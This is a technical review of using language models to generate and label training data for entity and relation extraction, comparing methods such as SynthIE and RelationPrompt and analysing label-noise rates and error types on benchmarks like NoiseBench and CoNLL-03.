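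A newer generator may still produce data that doesn't help, especially in languages it writes badly. In *When Does Data Augmentation Help?*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write labelled sentences in Fongbe, a language with about 2.3 million speakers, mainly in Benin. When they added 492 generated sentences to 4,343 human-labelled ones, the student's F1 fell from 84.2 to 82.4. In a sample of 50 generated examples, about 60% had missing or misplaced tone marks on the entities, and about 30% had inconsistent labels, such as a place name that started with an I tag instead of a B.

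The study's prompt asked for one token and label per line, the format that had worked worst in ProgGen. If Gemini had listed names and types instead, a program would have written the B and I labels, which would have prevented the inconsistent sequences but not the wrong tone marks. In Hausa, which has far more speakers and more text online, the same method produced only about two usable NER sentences, so the study provides no evidence on whether generated data would help there.

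Later work also requires generated sentences to contain given names, which can come from outside the model. In *Naamah*, Kulkarni and Rajeev P (2026) took the names of people, places and organisations from DBpedia, a public knowledge base, and had a 24-billion-parameter model for Indian languages write Sanskrit sentences around them. They included foreign names in Sanskrit script so that a student model would have to learn from grammar and context instead of memorising familiar names. The dataset has 102,942 sentences, and the best student reached an F1 of 0.96 on test sentences from the same generated dataset. This score shows that the student learned how the generator writes and labels sentences, but the student may do much worse on real Sanskrit, which joins words in more complex ways.

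Projects with some human labels can also limit the influence of generated ones. *SynCABEL* (2026) covers biomedical entity linking, which matches mentions to entries in a knowledge base. For each entry, the generator writes possible mentions and then a sentence for each. During training, *SynCABEL* repeats the human-labelled examples until they make up half of the data.

### Filling gaps in real data

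Joint generation can also supply particular cases that the real training data lacks. In *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents*, Macalaba, Solatorio and colleagues (2026) wanted to find references to surveys, registries and other datasets in reports on refugees and conflict. Some references are names, such as "Demographic and Health Survey", and others are descriptions, such as "survey of Javanese farm households".

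Most of the pipeline labels existing text. A small model trained on research papers proposed mentions in real reports, and GPT-4o accepted, rejected or trimmed them. GPT-4o mini then wrote extra passages for kinds of mention that were rare or absent in the reports. The team used more than 100 prompt templates covering six fields, including health, education and food security, and filled them with dataset names from lists.

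A program discarded any passage that didn't contain the requested dataset name word for word. It also rejected labels that included a stand-alone publication year or ended in a stray preposition or verb. These checks cover form and boundaries but can't determine whether a phrase refers to a dataset.

To teach the student model to avoid false positives, like those GPT-3.5 produced in ProgGen when a phrase resembled an entity but wasn't one, the researchers generated pairs of similar sentences with different labels. For example, "LSMS" is a dataset mention when an analysis uses the Living Standards Measurement Survey, but "the LSMS team" refers to people. Likewise, "household consumption survey data" is a dataset mention, while "we conducted household surveys" describes an activity.

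Macalaba and colleagues trained a version of GLiNER on the real and generated passages together and tested it on 1,706 human-checked passages. The model had a precision of 74.1% and a recall of 70.5%. A partial match counted as correct if the two spans shared at least half of their combined words. False positives remained a problem despite the contrasting pairs. Of the 217 wrong predictions, 144 were in passages with no dataset mention, and in World Bank project documents only five of 16 predictions were right. The team didn't train a student without the generated passages, so it isn't known whether, or how much, those passages helped.

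## Choosing the facts first and generating text to express them

Label-first generation chooses the facts before the model writes any text, so the model doesn't have to label its own sentences. The labels can still be wrong, but for a different reason than in joint generation: the text may add facts or leave some out.

### Why writing is easier than extracting

Josifoski, Šakota and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to closed information extraction, a strict form of RE, in *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation*. Every entity and relation in the answer must be an entry in a given knowledge base, here Wikidata, and the answer must include every fact in the text that the knowledge base can express. For "Maria Lopez joined Siemens", the system has to identify the right Maria Lopez and match "joined" to Wikidata's "employer" relation. Human annotators would have to know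 millions of entries, so the existing datasets were small or noisy.

Language models couldn't do the task either. GPT-3.5 often found the main facts in a text but couldn't match them to the right Wikidata entries. A model doesn't have to do this matching when it writes text from given facts. If a program supplies the triple (Maria Lopez, employer, Siemens), the program already has the entries for the names, and the model only has to write a sentence. Josifoski and colleagues call this difference in difficulty an asymmetry and expect it in other tasks with structured answers, such as entity linking. The argument is weaker when a model can already label text well, for example when the only labels are person, organisation and location.

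### Sampling facts that belong together

The resulting pipeline, SynthIE, starts from a filtered copy of Wikidata. This copy contains the 2.7 million entities and 888 relations that occur in the training set of REBEL, a distantly supervised dataset that pairs Wikipedia abstracts with Wikidata triples. About 17.7 million triples connect these entities.

Triples drawn at random from this collection rarely fit into one text, because most real passages concern one or two main entities. SynthIE therefore builds each set by a random walk. It starts from an entity or a triple, then repeatedly picks a subject and one of the entities linked to it. The number of triples varies around a mean of three. To keep the set coherent, the walk favours entities it has already used. An entity outside the set has a weight of 1, and an entity inside it has the weight

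(N + 1 − r)^7

where N is the number of entities in the set and r is the entity's rank. The paper doesn't fully define the rank, so the following example assumes that entities are ranked in the order they joined.

Suppose the walk starts with (Siemens, headquarters location, Munich). With two entities in the set, Siemens has a weight of 2^7 = 128 and Munich has a weight of 1, so Siemens is the likely subject of the next triple, which might be (Siemens, founded by, Werner von Siemens). With three entities, the weights are 2,187 for Siemens, 128 for Munich and 1 for Werner von Siemens. The walk will probably return to Siemens, but it could pick Munich and add (Munich, country, Germany).

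Josifoski and colleagues chose the exponent by inspecting sample sets. Exponents of 7 and 10 both gave coherent sets, but with 10 every triple was about the same entity.

The language model is then prompted to write a text that states only these triples. A correct answer would be "Siemens, founded by Werner von Siemens, has its headquarters in Munich, Germany."

### Making rare relations more common

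An ordinary random walk keeps passing through well-connected entities, such as countries, and oversamples their relations. After every 20,000 sets of facts, SynthIE counts what it has sampled and makes rare entities and relations more likely to be chosen. The walk can still miss a rare relation that occurs only in a part of the graph it seldom reaches, so SynthIE also starts walks from rare entities or relations, switching between the two every 20,000 sets.

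The table shows how often the relations occur in each dataset.

| Dataset | Rarest relation | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Most common relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | 1 | 4 | 34 | 432 | 716,679 |
| SynthIE training set | 65 | 934 | 1,380 | 3,629 | 479,250 |

Even the rarest relation in the generated data has more examples than the median relation in REBEL. The distribution is still uneven, but less so than in REBEL. The most common relation occurs about 350 times as often as the median one, compared with about 21,000 times in REBEL.

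OpenAI's code-davinci-002, which was free to use at the time, generated the 1.8 million training texts. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generated only about 60,000 validation and test texts, at a cost of $223.55.

### How well the texts match the triples

Here precision and recall measure how well the text matches a fixed set of triples, whereas they usually measure how well labels match a fixed text. Precision is the share of the facts stated in the text that belong to the chosen set. Recall is the share of the chosen triples that the text states.

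Suppose the model had written "Siemens, which Werner von Siemens and Johann Georg Halske founded in Berlin, now has its headquarters in Munich." This text states four facts: two founders, a place of foundation and a headquarters. Only two of them are in the set, so precision is 2/4. The text leaves out one of the set's three triples, that Munich is in Germany, so recall is 2/3.

For a student model, the facts about Halske and Berlin are unannotated, meaning that the text states them and the schema covers them but the labels omit them. The triple about Germany is a label that the text does not support. Low precision in this setting therefore indicates that the labels are incomplete, and low recall indicates that some of them are false.

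To check the quality of the texts, Josifoski and colleagues took 50 random triple sets from REBEL's test data and had both models write a text for each. Crowd workers marked which triples each text stated, and three of the researchers looked for additional facts without knowing where the text came from. The team dropped six sets because of problems in the original data.

| Text | Precision | Micro-recall | Macro-recall |
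|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL's original Wikipedia text | 29.4% | 56.1% | 24.2% |
| Code-davinci-002 (wrote the training set) | 57.4% | 70.4% | 50.7% |
| Text-davinci-003 (wrote test texts only) | 84.8% | 78.5% | 72.1% |

Text from both models matched the triples better than REBEL's own text did, but the model with the best figures did not write the students' training set. In the sample from the model that did, over 40% of the stated facts were unannotated, and the texts left out about 30% of the triples.

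The sample is small, and the crowd workers agreed only weakly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.22 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The precision figures are upper limits, because the authors may have overlooked some facts. The check also used triple sets from REBEL instead of SynthIE's random walk, so it tests the text generation but not the sampling of facts.

REBEL's 56.1% recall implies that 44% of its labels are wrong, but in a second check by the same team, paid students judged 92.7% of the labels on 360 REBEL texts correct. The team chose texts with plenty of facts to extract, which excluded some of the worst cases. One REBEL example pairs the triple (Cleveland Cavaliers, league, National Basketball Association) with a passage about a college player that never mentions the Cavaliers. REBEL's true error rate is therefore uncertain, but both checks found that its labels omit many facts.

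Such mismatches are common in datasets that pair existing text with existing triples. In GenWiki, for example, the paired text leaves out 58.1% of the triples, according to a figure cited in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026).

### Choosing only part of the label

SynthIE fixes complete triples before generating any text. In *RelationPrompt*, an earlier method for extracting relations with no labelled examples, Chia, Bing and colleagues (2022) fixed only the relation. They first used human-labelled or distantly supervised sentences for other relations to train GPT-2, a small early language model, to take a relation's name and write a sentence followed by the two entities. They then gave it the name of a new relation, such as "Military Rank", and it wrote examples. A program discarded any example whose entities weren't in the sentence,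 and generation continued until each relation had 250 examples.

The student learned from the original sentences first and then from the generated ones. In tests with ten new relations and several triples per sentence, the generated examples raised F1 from 11.0 to 24.6 on FewRel, a human-labelled benchmark, and from 15.7 to 31.2 on a distantly supervised one, though these scores are still low. When the test supplied the entities and the student only had to choose the relation, F1 on FewRel rose from 55.6 to 80.0. Generating up to 2,000 examples per relation brought no further gain.

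A relation's name is not always enough for the model to generate a sentence that expresses the relation. For "Political Partner", GPT-2 wrote a sentence about a man who was a leading Republican, which is closer to party membership. For "Head of Government", it wrote "The Prime Minister is the Prime Minister of Pakistan", which doesn't name anyone. The extraction model trained on the generated text did well on specific relations, such as which team drafted a player, and worse on broad ones, such as "Employer".

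Another of GPT-2's sentences calls the painter Peter Paul Rubens a Czechoslovak politician. This is false, but it's a usable example of "Country of Citizenship", because an extraction system should report what a text states, whether or not it's true.

Each generated sentence came with a single triple, although real sentences often state several. At inference, Chia and colleagues therefore had the student model propose many candidate triples and kept those above a probability threshold. Without this step, F1 on a validation set fell from 28.4 to 14.5.

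*LentEx* (Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues, 2026) also fixed only part of the label in advance. Its task is to name something that a text implies without stating it, such as the name of the sport in a sports commentary. Claude 3 Sonnet first proposed 100 pairs of a text type and a hidden entity type, then wrote about 100 texts with their answers for each pair. The pairs control which topics the data covers, but the model still chooses each answer, so the method is close to joint generation.

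In a manual check of 2,000 examples, 98% of the texts matched their text type and 91.5% of the answers were correct. When the model wrote all the texts first and labelled them afterwards, 91% of the answers were correct. Bodhwani and colleagues take this as support for writing the text and answer together, but a difference of half a percentage point is too small to show an advantage.

Unusually, the text in this task must not contain the answer. The team removed examples with a high Rouge-L score, which measures shared word sequences. That catches near-copies, but it could easily miss the single word "tennis" in a long commentary. Searching each text for its answer would be more direct.

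The student, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, came closer to the generated answers than Claude 3 Haiku did, but this comparison partly rewards the student for imitating the model that generated its training data. The team got better evidence by grouping documents from 11 real datasets according to the student's answers. These groups matched the true categories slightly better than those from the best embedding model, with an average score of 59.5 against 58.5.

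### Case notes written from sampled records

Label-first generation can also help when the real text is private. *Two Directions for Clinical Data Generation with Large Language Models* (2024) compared labelling sentences from real health records with generating new ones from definitions of Alzheimer's symptoms. The generated sentences contained no sensitive information.

Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, used the approach for social workers' notes, which can identify a client through the sequence of events even without a name. They had access to about 63,000 notes on 1,682 clients of a US housing agency. Their pipeline has four main steps:

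1. A model on the team's own machines turns each real note into a record with up to 40 fields, such as housing status, services provided and next steps.
2. A program estimates how often each value occurs and how values change from one note to the next.
3. It samples new records from these statistics, which gives each invented client a history.
4. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 writes a note from each record, with the client's earlier notes as context and a few redacted real notes as examples of style.

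The external model never receives the real records. The published dataset has 3,137 notes on 87 invented clients, each paired with its record.

One published example shows how the facts and the text can diverge. The record describes an unemployed, irritable client with a mental health problem. The note includes all of this, but adds trouble sleeping and an appointment on "Tuesday 05/28", a date that fell on a Wednesday in 2025. The record also gives the visit type as "intake", while the note describes a follow-up visit. This mismatch comes partly from the sampled record, which also lists a follow-up check-in and belongs to the client's second visit. Sampling each field from realistic statistics doesn't guarantee that the fields are consistent with each other.

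Across the whole dataset, a word search found 68.7% of the concrete facts, such as housing status and documents, in the notes. A language model acting as judge found more, 91.7%, mostly because it recognised other wordings. It also judged that the notes contradicted 3.8% of all recorded values, and three quarters of these concerned the visit type. Lin and colleagues didn't validate the judge against human readers or measure how many facts the notes added.

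To test whether the notes are useful, the team trained a classifier on them to predict a client's main need. On real notes, it reached 83% of the macro-F1 of a classifier trained on real notes. A classifier trained on notes that GPT-5.2 wrote from a one-line description reached 51%. Much of this lead came from having more notes, because there were only 162 of the simpler ones. With only 162 of the pipeline's notes for training, the score fell to 56%. The pipeline also used real style examples, so the remaining gap can't be attributed to choosing the facts first alone.

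### How the text goes wrong

The most troublesome errors are added facts. Given only the triple that the Cleveland Cavaliers play in the National Basketball Association, code-davinci-002 also wrote that the team is based in Cleveland, Ohio, and named its conference and division. If the schema includes a team's location, the student model is trained on text that clearly states the location but has no label for it. *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction* (2024) examines how such examples affect a student model. Additions outside the schema, such as a remark that the team is popular, don't create missing labels.

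Newer models still add facts. Priyanka and colleagues compared prompted models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemma 4, with older models trained specifically to turn triples into text. The prompted models omitted and contradicted fewer triples but added more unsupported details. People checked 220 of the texts and found problems in a similar share of each group's output. Two language models used as judges detected omissions and contradictions but not unsupported details. Cleaning data with such a judge may therefore leave in unsupported details, the error current generators are most prone to.

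Omissions depend more on the size of the model. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) had nine open-weight models write texts in four languages from sets of one to nine triples. As judged by Kimi K3, models with over 100 billion parameters left out facts in at most 0.5% of texts, and the smallest models did so in 7% to 10%. Kimi K3 was somewhat more lenient than the human annotators, so the true rates may be higher. Accuracy generally fell as the number of triples grew, which favours small sets like SynthIE's.

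A model can also "correct" a false fact it has been given. When Llama 4 Scout was told that the Battle of White Mountain took place in 2013, it wrote the true year, 1620, so the sentence was accurate but didn't match its label. Such corrections are a problem for projects that use invented facts to stop student models from relying on memorised ones. They seem to be rare, however, since sentences generated from altered facts scored only 0.05 points lower than those generated from true ones on a five-point scale for faithfulness to the triples.

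Finally, the text may state the right facts in a way that no person would. Text-davinci-003, the more accurate of the two models that generated SynthIE's text, tended to copy the names of Wikidata's relations. It wrote that the United States "contains the administrative territorial entity of Wisconsin", and that the 1999 Nunavut general election took place in 1999. It also described Pix Brook as "the mouth of the watercourse River Hiz", which is backwards, since the brook flows into the river. In the original Wikipedia text, the brook "meets the River Hiz". A student model that has learned to rely on Wikidata's wording may miss the relation in ordinary prose.

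Real text also contains facts that a knowledge base can't express. "He plays the guitar", for example, doesn't identify the person. SynthIE's texts are built around facts that Wikidata can express, so they give its students few examples of sentences from which they should extract nothing. Josifoski and colleagues suspect this is one reason their students did much worse on real text than on generated text. They suggest adding such examples to the training data.

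Lin and colleagues' generated notes differ from real ones in style and content. A classifier using only 16 surface features, such as punctuation and sentence length, could often tell them apart. About 9% of the real notes are email threads, but none of the generated ones are. The sampled records also omit details. For example, 7% of them name someone the caseworker contacted, compared with 42% of the real records. Improving the model's writing wouldn't fix this, because the missing details were never in its input.

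## Which errors generated labels contain, and how many

Researchers usually measure the quality of generated labels by having a model label text that people have already labelled and counting the differences. The count depends heavily on the model and the prompt, and also on how reliable the human labels are.

### Errors in entity labels

For the sentence "Maria Lopez joined Siemens in Munich in March", the correct labels are Maria Lopez (person), Siemens (organisation) and Munich (location). Each row of the table makes one change to these labels.

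| Error | Example | How strict F1 counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing mention | Munich has no label | One missed entity |
| False positive | March is labelled as a location | One wrong mark |
| Type error | Munich is labelled as an organisation | One wrong mark and one missed entity |
| Boundary error | Only "Lopez" is labelled as a person | One wrong mark and one missed entity |

Some labels don't fit this scheme. If a model labels "Lopez" as an organisation, both the span and the type are wrong. In NoiseBench, a type error must have the right span and a boundary error must have the right type, so this label is neither. Kim and colleagues count any overlap between two labels of different types as a type mismatch, even if the spans share only one character. Error shares from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

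### Facts missing from relation labels

In RE, the labels can omit facts that the text states. *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction* defines the omitted facts as a set difference:

H = T_C \ T

Here T_C is the set of triples the text states, T is the set of triples in the labels, and H contains everything in T_C that is not in T.

Suppose the text is "Maria Lopez, who was born in Seville, joined Siemens, a company with 300,000 employees", and the only label is (Maria Lopez, employer, Siemens). H then contains two triples, (Maria Lopez, place of birth, Seville) and (Siemens, number of employees, 300,000). If the schema covers employers and birthplaces but not company size, the birthplace is an unannotated fact, which the paper calls a relevant hallucination. The number of employees is correctly left out of the labels, and the paper calls that triple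 an irrelevant hallucination.

Labels can be wrong because they omit facts, even when a model invents nothing. DocRED, a dataset of real documents with human-checked labels, averages 12.5 triples per training document. Re-DocRED, a later relabelling of the same 3,053 documents, averages 28.1, so the original labels contained fewer than half as many facts.

The opposite difference, T \ T_C, contains labels that the text doesn't support. REBEL's distantly supervised labels have both problems.

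### Noise rates on the same news text

For NER, NoiseBench allows direct comparison of label sources because Merdjanovska and colleagues kept the sentences the same and changed only the labels. The 5,885 sentences come from 400 CoNLL-03 news articles and contain 9,685 entities of four types: person, organisation, location and miscellaneous. The reference labels come from a corrected version of CoNLL-03.

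The six noisy sets include the expert, crowdsourced and distantly supervised labels described earlier. A second crowdsourced set uses the correct label whenever at least one worker gave it, which shows how good the crowd's labels could be if they were combined perfectly. Another set combines 16 automatic sources, such as lists of first names and models trained on other data. GPT-3.5 labeled the last set, using a description of the task and one fixed example of the output format.

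| Source of labels | Noise share | Entities marked | Missing | False positive | Type | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% | 9,644 | 10.0% | 2.8% | 74.0% | 13.3% |
| Crowd, perfectly combined | 15.3% | 8,607 | 59.6% | 8.7% | 17.0% | 14.7% |
| Distant supervision | 31.3% | 7,329 | 65.4% | 10.5% | 12.9% | 11.1% |
| Crowd, majority vote | 36.6% | 7,188 | 61.9% | 10.2% | 16.0% | 11.9% |
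| 16 automatic sources | 40.4% | 10,640 | 17.4% | 34.6% | 36.3% | 11.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 11,349 | 22.5% | 45.4% | 28.3% | 3.7% |

The last four columns show each kind of error as a share of all errors in that row.

GPT-3.5 had the highest noise share. Half of its marks were wrong, compared with a quarter of the crowd's, and many of the wrong ones were on ordinary nouns. It did not overlook the most entities, though, and it labelled 59% of the true ones correctly, compared with 55% for the crowd's majority vote. The crowd and the knowledge base mostly erred by leaving entities out.

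### Newer models and other prompts

In August 2026, Merdjanovska and colleagues published a similar comparison using two newer open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B. Besides the NoiseBench text, they used OntoNotes (18 types), Wikigold (Wikipedia text with four types) and BC5CDR (biomedical abstracts with diseases and chemicals).

They tried four kinds of prompt. The basic prompt describes each type in one sentence and specifies the output format, and the schema prompt is more detailed. The other two, EvoPrompt and DiZiNER, revise a prompt over several rounds, here using 100 unlabelled sentences. The largest error share in each row is in bold.

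| Dataset | Model and prompt | Missing | False positive | Type | Boundary | Label F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | gpt-oss, EvoPrompt | **31.1%** | 29.4% | 9.3% | 30.2% | 70.8 |
| OntoNotes | gpt-oss, basic | 31.8% | **35.7%** | 8.6% | 23.9% | 67.0 |
| OntoNotes | Qwen3, DiZiNER | **58.3%** | 16.3% | 5.0% | 20.4% | 60.7 |
| NoiseBench | gpt-oss, schema | 27.2% | 16.1% | **28.5%** | 28.2% | 85.0 |
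| NoiseBench | gpt-oss, EvoPrompt | 20.7% | 18.9% | **50.2%** | 10.2% | 80.5 |
| NoiseBench | gpt-oss, basic | 17.0% | **43.1%** | 31.9% | 8.0% | 75.1 |
| BC5CDR | gpt-oss, schema | **63.0%** | 18.5% | 0.3% | 18.2% | 74.1 |
| BC5CDR | gpt-oss, DiZiNER | **53.5%** | 12.3% | 0.3% | 33.9% | 73.0 |
| BC5CDR | Qwen3, DiZiNER | **49.3%** | 33.4% | 0.6% | 16.7% | 69.6 |
| Wikigold | gpt-oss, schema | 26.7% | **32.0%** | 24.7% | 16.6% | 79.6 |
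| Wikigold | gpt-oss, EvoPrompt | 13.5% | **64.3%** | 11.8% | 10.4% | 75.9 |
| Wikigold | Qwen3, DiZiNER | 34.0% | **46.2%** | 11.9% | 7.9% | 72.7 |

A model's most common error can differ between datasets. With EvoPrompt, half of gpt-oss's errors on the NoiseBench text were wrong types, while nearly two thirds of its errors on Wikigold were false positives. On BC5CDR, missing mentions were the most common error with every prompt, and type errors were very rare, presumably because diseases are hard to confuse with chemicals.

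The prompt also affects which errors the same model makes on the same text. The F1 scores and error shares imply that, for every 100 true entities in the NoiseBench text, gpt-oss produced about 16 false positives with the basic prompt and three with the schema prompt. Missing mentions barely changed, from about six to five. By the same calculation, GPT-3.5's labels had 34 false positives and 17 missing mentions.

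With the schema prompt, gpt-oss's labels had a noise share of 15.0%, about the same as the perfectly combined crowd labels but well above the experts' 5.5%. The team chose three of the four to six label sets for each dataset to cover a wide range of quality, and didn't search for the best prompt. The range from 60.7 to 85.0 therefore doesn't show the best these models can do.

Blevins and colleagues gave three hosted models from 2025 the same guidelines as Universal NER's human annotators. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with an average F1 of 0.497 against the main human annotator, ahead of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The F1 between two human annotators was 0.741.

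On one English test set, people marked 682 entities and GPT-5 Mini marked 1,262. Even if the model had found every human-marked entity, its precision would have been only 54%. In Hebrew and Korean, all three models marked 30% to 60% fewer entities than people did, so a project can't assume that a model will make the same errors in other languages as in English. The team chose these models partly for their low cost and didn't tune the prompt. Stronger models released since then may make fewer errors.

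Some published error rates are much lower. For FiNERweb, Golde and colleagues used Qwen3-235B to check 25 passages per language, and it marked about 6% of the annotations as wrong and a further 6% as missing. However, FiNERweb has no fixed schema, so any plausible type could pass, and the check used no human labels. The figures therefore don't show how well such labels would fit a particular project's schema. When Qwen3-235B labelled text itself in the 2026 comparison, its F1 against human labels was between 60.7 and 72.7.

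### Why the labels go wrong

Many errors come from annotation rules that the model couldn't have inferred. In a CoNLL-03 football report, "Japan" means the national team, so the correct type is organisation. The basic prompt for the NoiseBench text listed countries under locations and teams under organisations, but had no rule for a team named after its country. Labelling "Japan" as a location is therefore reasonable, but it counts as a type error.

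Models do not always follow the guidelines they are given. Blevins and colleagues' models were given the rule that geopolitical entities count as organisations, but still failed to apply it. The models also confused nationalities with locations.

Training on human labels doesn't eliminate type errors. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the human-labelled CoNLL-03 dataset and reached an F1 of 93.9. Wrong types made up 38% of the model's remaining errors. For example, it labelled "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" as a location, but the human label is miscellaneous because CoNLL-03 puts adjectives derived from names in that class.

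Specialist schemas have more rules of this kind. The NCBI Disease corpus has separate classes for specific diseases, groups of diseases, disease names used as modifiers, and phrases that name several diseases at once (composite mentions). According to *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, a model given "Saethre-Chotzen, Crouzon, and Pfeiffer syndromes" marked only "Pfeiffer syndromes", as a specific disease, instead of the whole phrase as a composite mention. The models also tended to skip modifiers, such as "breast cancer" in "breast cancer families".

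Models tend to produce false positives for vaguely defined entity types. CoNLL-03's miscellaneous class covers events, nationalities, products and much else, so almost any capitalised phrase can seem to fit it. Zhan and colleagues' model labelled the rugby competition "Super 12" as miscellaneous, but the human annotators had left it unmarked. GPT-3.5's NoiseBench labels probably had the same weakness. A student model trained on them had 95% precision on persons but only 13% on miscellaneous entities.

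Long lists of types may cause labelling errors, but the evidence is unclear. Ye and Mitchell (2026), in *Where do LLMs currently stand on biomedical NER*, gave several models ten labelled examples per prompt and compared them with smaller models trained on the full human-labelled data.

| Dataset | Types | Mistral Small 3.1 | GPT-4o | Best trained small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 1 | 0.724 | 0.745 | 0.891 |
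| BC5CDR | 2 | 0.770 | 0.764 | 0.940 |
| MedMentions | 21 | 0.509 | 0.457 | 0.639 |

Scores in all three columns fall sharply with 21 types. Mistral reaches about 80% of the trained model's score on every dataset, so the longer list doesn't seem to hurt it more than it hurts a model trained for the task. GPT-4o falls further behind, from over 80% of the trained model's score to 72%. In the 2026 comparison, type errors made up less than a tenth of the errors on OntoNotes, which has 18 types. The larger schema may cause more errors by adding things to find, such as dates and quantities, than by making the types easier to confuse.

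Models also differ in how many mentions they annotate. On MedMentions, GPT-4o and Mistral made about as many annotations as the human experts. Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 made far fewer, so most of their errors were missed mentions. Asking them to annotate more had little effect.

Finally, some answers don't fit the text or the required format. With ten examples in the prompt, Gemma 3 returned unusable output for 48% of the MedMentions abstracts, compared with 2.8% for Mistral and 0.3% for GPT-4o. Typical failures were broken JSON and annotations listed at the end instead of inside the text. Ye and Mitchell left these abstracts out of the F1 scores, so the scores overstate how well the less reliable models performed. If a pipeline kept such a text without labels, every entity in it would be a missing mention.

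The choice of output format can cause far more errors than the choice of model. When Zhan and colleagues trained eight models to put brackets around the entities in a sentence, the models averaged an F1 of 93.6 on CoNLL-03. The average was 61.6 when the models had to give each entity's character positions instead.

### Errors in the human labels

All these rates treat the human labels as correct, but some of those labels are wrong. Estimates of the share of incorrect labels in CoNLL-03 range from about 4% to 7%. Rücker and Akbik (2023) produced *CleanCoNLL*, the corrected version that NoiseBench uses as its reference. They linked entities to Wikipedia pages and used the links to check the entity types. In one sentence, "William Hill" was originally labeled as a person, but the link showed that it was a company.

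They also looked for errors by training a model on most of the corpus and having it label sentences containing names it hadn't seen. People then reviewed each label that differed from the model's, and changed 521 of 1,020 in the first round. Altogether, the project corrected 7.0% of the labels, and 9.4% of those in the test set.

Such errors matter most when a model is already very accurate. Before the corrections, 47% of a leading NER model's apparent errors were actually correct predictions, compared with 6% afterwards.

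Correcting labels is difficult. *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (2022) found that many of the changes in an earlier, largely automatic correction of CoNLL-03 were wrong. Rücker and Akbik started from that corrected version but checked it further. Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos produced another corrected test set in *CoNLL#* (2024).

Language models can find human errors in other tasks too. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) combined the answers of four models on datasets labeled for whether one text is factually consistent with another. Two of the researchers reviewed every disagreement with the original labels and agreed with the models in about 46% of them. When the models' combined confidence exceeded 95%, the human label was wrong in over two thirds of cases. The researchers found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels, depending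 on the dataset. The task needs only a yes or no for each pair of texts, so these rates may not apply to NER or RE.

NoiseBench measures GPT-3.5's 45.6% noise share against the corrected labels, so human errors can explain very little of it. In a manual check of 100 sentences on which versions of CoNLL-03 disagreed, only about 1% of the corrected labels were wrong. If NoiseBench had used the original labels instead, their errors would have accounted for at most about 5.5 percentage points.

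Human labelling errors could explain more of the measured noise on the other datasets in the 2026 comparison, which still use the original human labels. An earlier estimate put the error rate in a version of OntoNotes at around 8%. If that holds for the version used here, and gpt-oss was right in all those cases, human errors would account for roughly a quarter of the 29% noise share in its best OntoNotes labels. The true proportion is probably lower, since models and people often find the same cases difficult.

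### Mistakes and differences of convention

Some disagreements arise because labelling conventions differ, and neither label is a mistake. In "Italian team mate Roberto Baggio", CoNLL-03 labels "Italian" as miscellaneous because it's an adjective. Another project could reasonably label it as an organisation, since it refers to the national team, or leave it unlabelled. By contrast, labelling "CEO" as a person would be wrong under any ordinary definition of a named entity.

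A single annotation rule can change many labels. Rücker and Akbik at first gave adjectives derived from names the type of the entity they refer to, and their version of CoNLL-03 then differed from the original in 14.9% of labels. When they restored the original rule, the difference fell to 7.0%. In the German part of NoiseBench, the original expert labels have a noise share of 16.2%, but much of this comes from a 2006 revision that stopped marking such adjectives. Merdjanovska and colleagues note that this could count as a change in the guidelines rather than a correction.

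People also disagree when they follow the same guidelines. In *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), a second round of human NER labels on speech transcripts had an F1 of 0.79 against the first. In 88% of the disagreements, the annotators differed over whether a phrase was an entity or where it began and ended, and many of these differences followed a consistent pattern. A model that scores 0.79 on such a dataset may be doing about as well as a second person would.

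No one has measured how much of the noise in NoiseBench's GPT-3.5 labels reflects a different labelling convention rather than a mistake. Type errors, 28% of the total, are the most likely to reflect convention, because the class for a team or an adjective depends on the guidelines. False positives on ordinary nouns are harder to explain this way. For training a student model, the distinction matters only if the project has no preference between the conventions. A hospital that needs modifiers labelled will get worse training data from a generator that skips them, even if skipping them might be reasonable elsewhere.

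Kim and colleagues group disagreements by the human label and the model's label, so that locations labelled as organisations are counted separately from organisations labelled as locations, and they start with the largest group. This can help to separate mistakes from disagreements caused by a rule missing from the prompt. A large group in one direction often suggests a missing rule, but it can also be a repeated mistake. In ProgGen, for example, GPT-3.5 repeatedly labelled the word "directed" as a director. Someone still has to read the examples to tell which it is.

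## How label errors pass into the trained model

Label errors scattered at random tend to cancel out over many examples, so a student model doesn't copy every wrong label in its training data. But when the generator repeats an error on the same kind of case, the student usually learns it as a rule. The pattern of the errors can therefore matter more than their number.

### Random and systematic errors

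Suppose a project labels mentions of people, companies, hospitals and cities, and hospitals make up 20% of the mentions. One labeller finds every mention but gives a random 20% of them the wrong type. Another labels every mention correctly except the hospitals, which it never marks.

With the first labeller, about 80% of the hospitals still have the correct label, so more data helps. If the student is trained on five similar examples, such as names that follow "was admitted to", the correct label has a 94% chance of being in the majority, even if all the wrong labels are the same. With 25 examples, the chance is over 99.9%.

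The second labeller gives every hospital the label O, so the student learns that hospitals aren't entities. Ten times as much text wouldn't correct this, because the hospitals in the added text would be labelled O too.

The noise share ranks these two labellers in the wrong order. The first has an F1 of 0.80 and a noise share of 20%. The second has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, which gives an F1 of 0.89 and a noise share of 11%. But an ideal student could learn to label everything correctly from the first labeller, and could reach an F1 of only 0.89 from the second.

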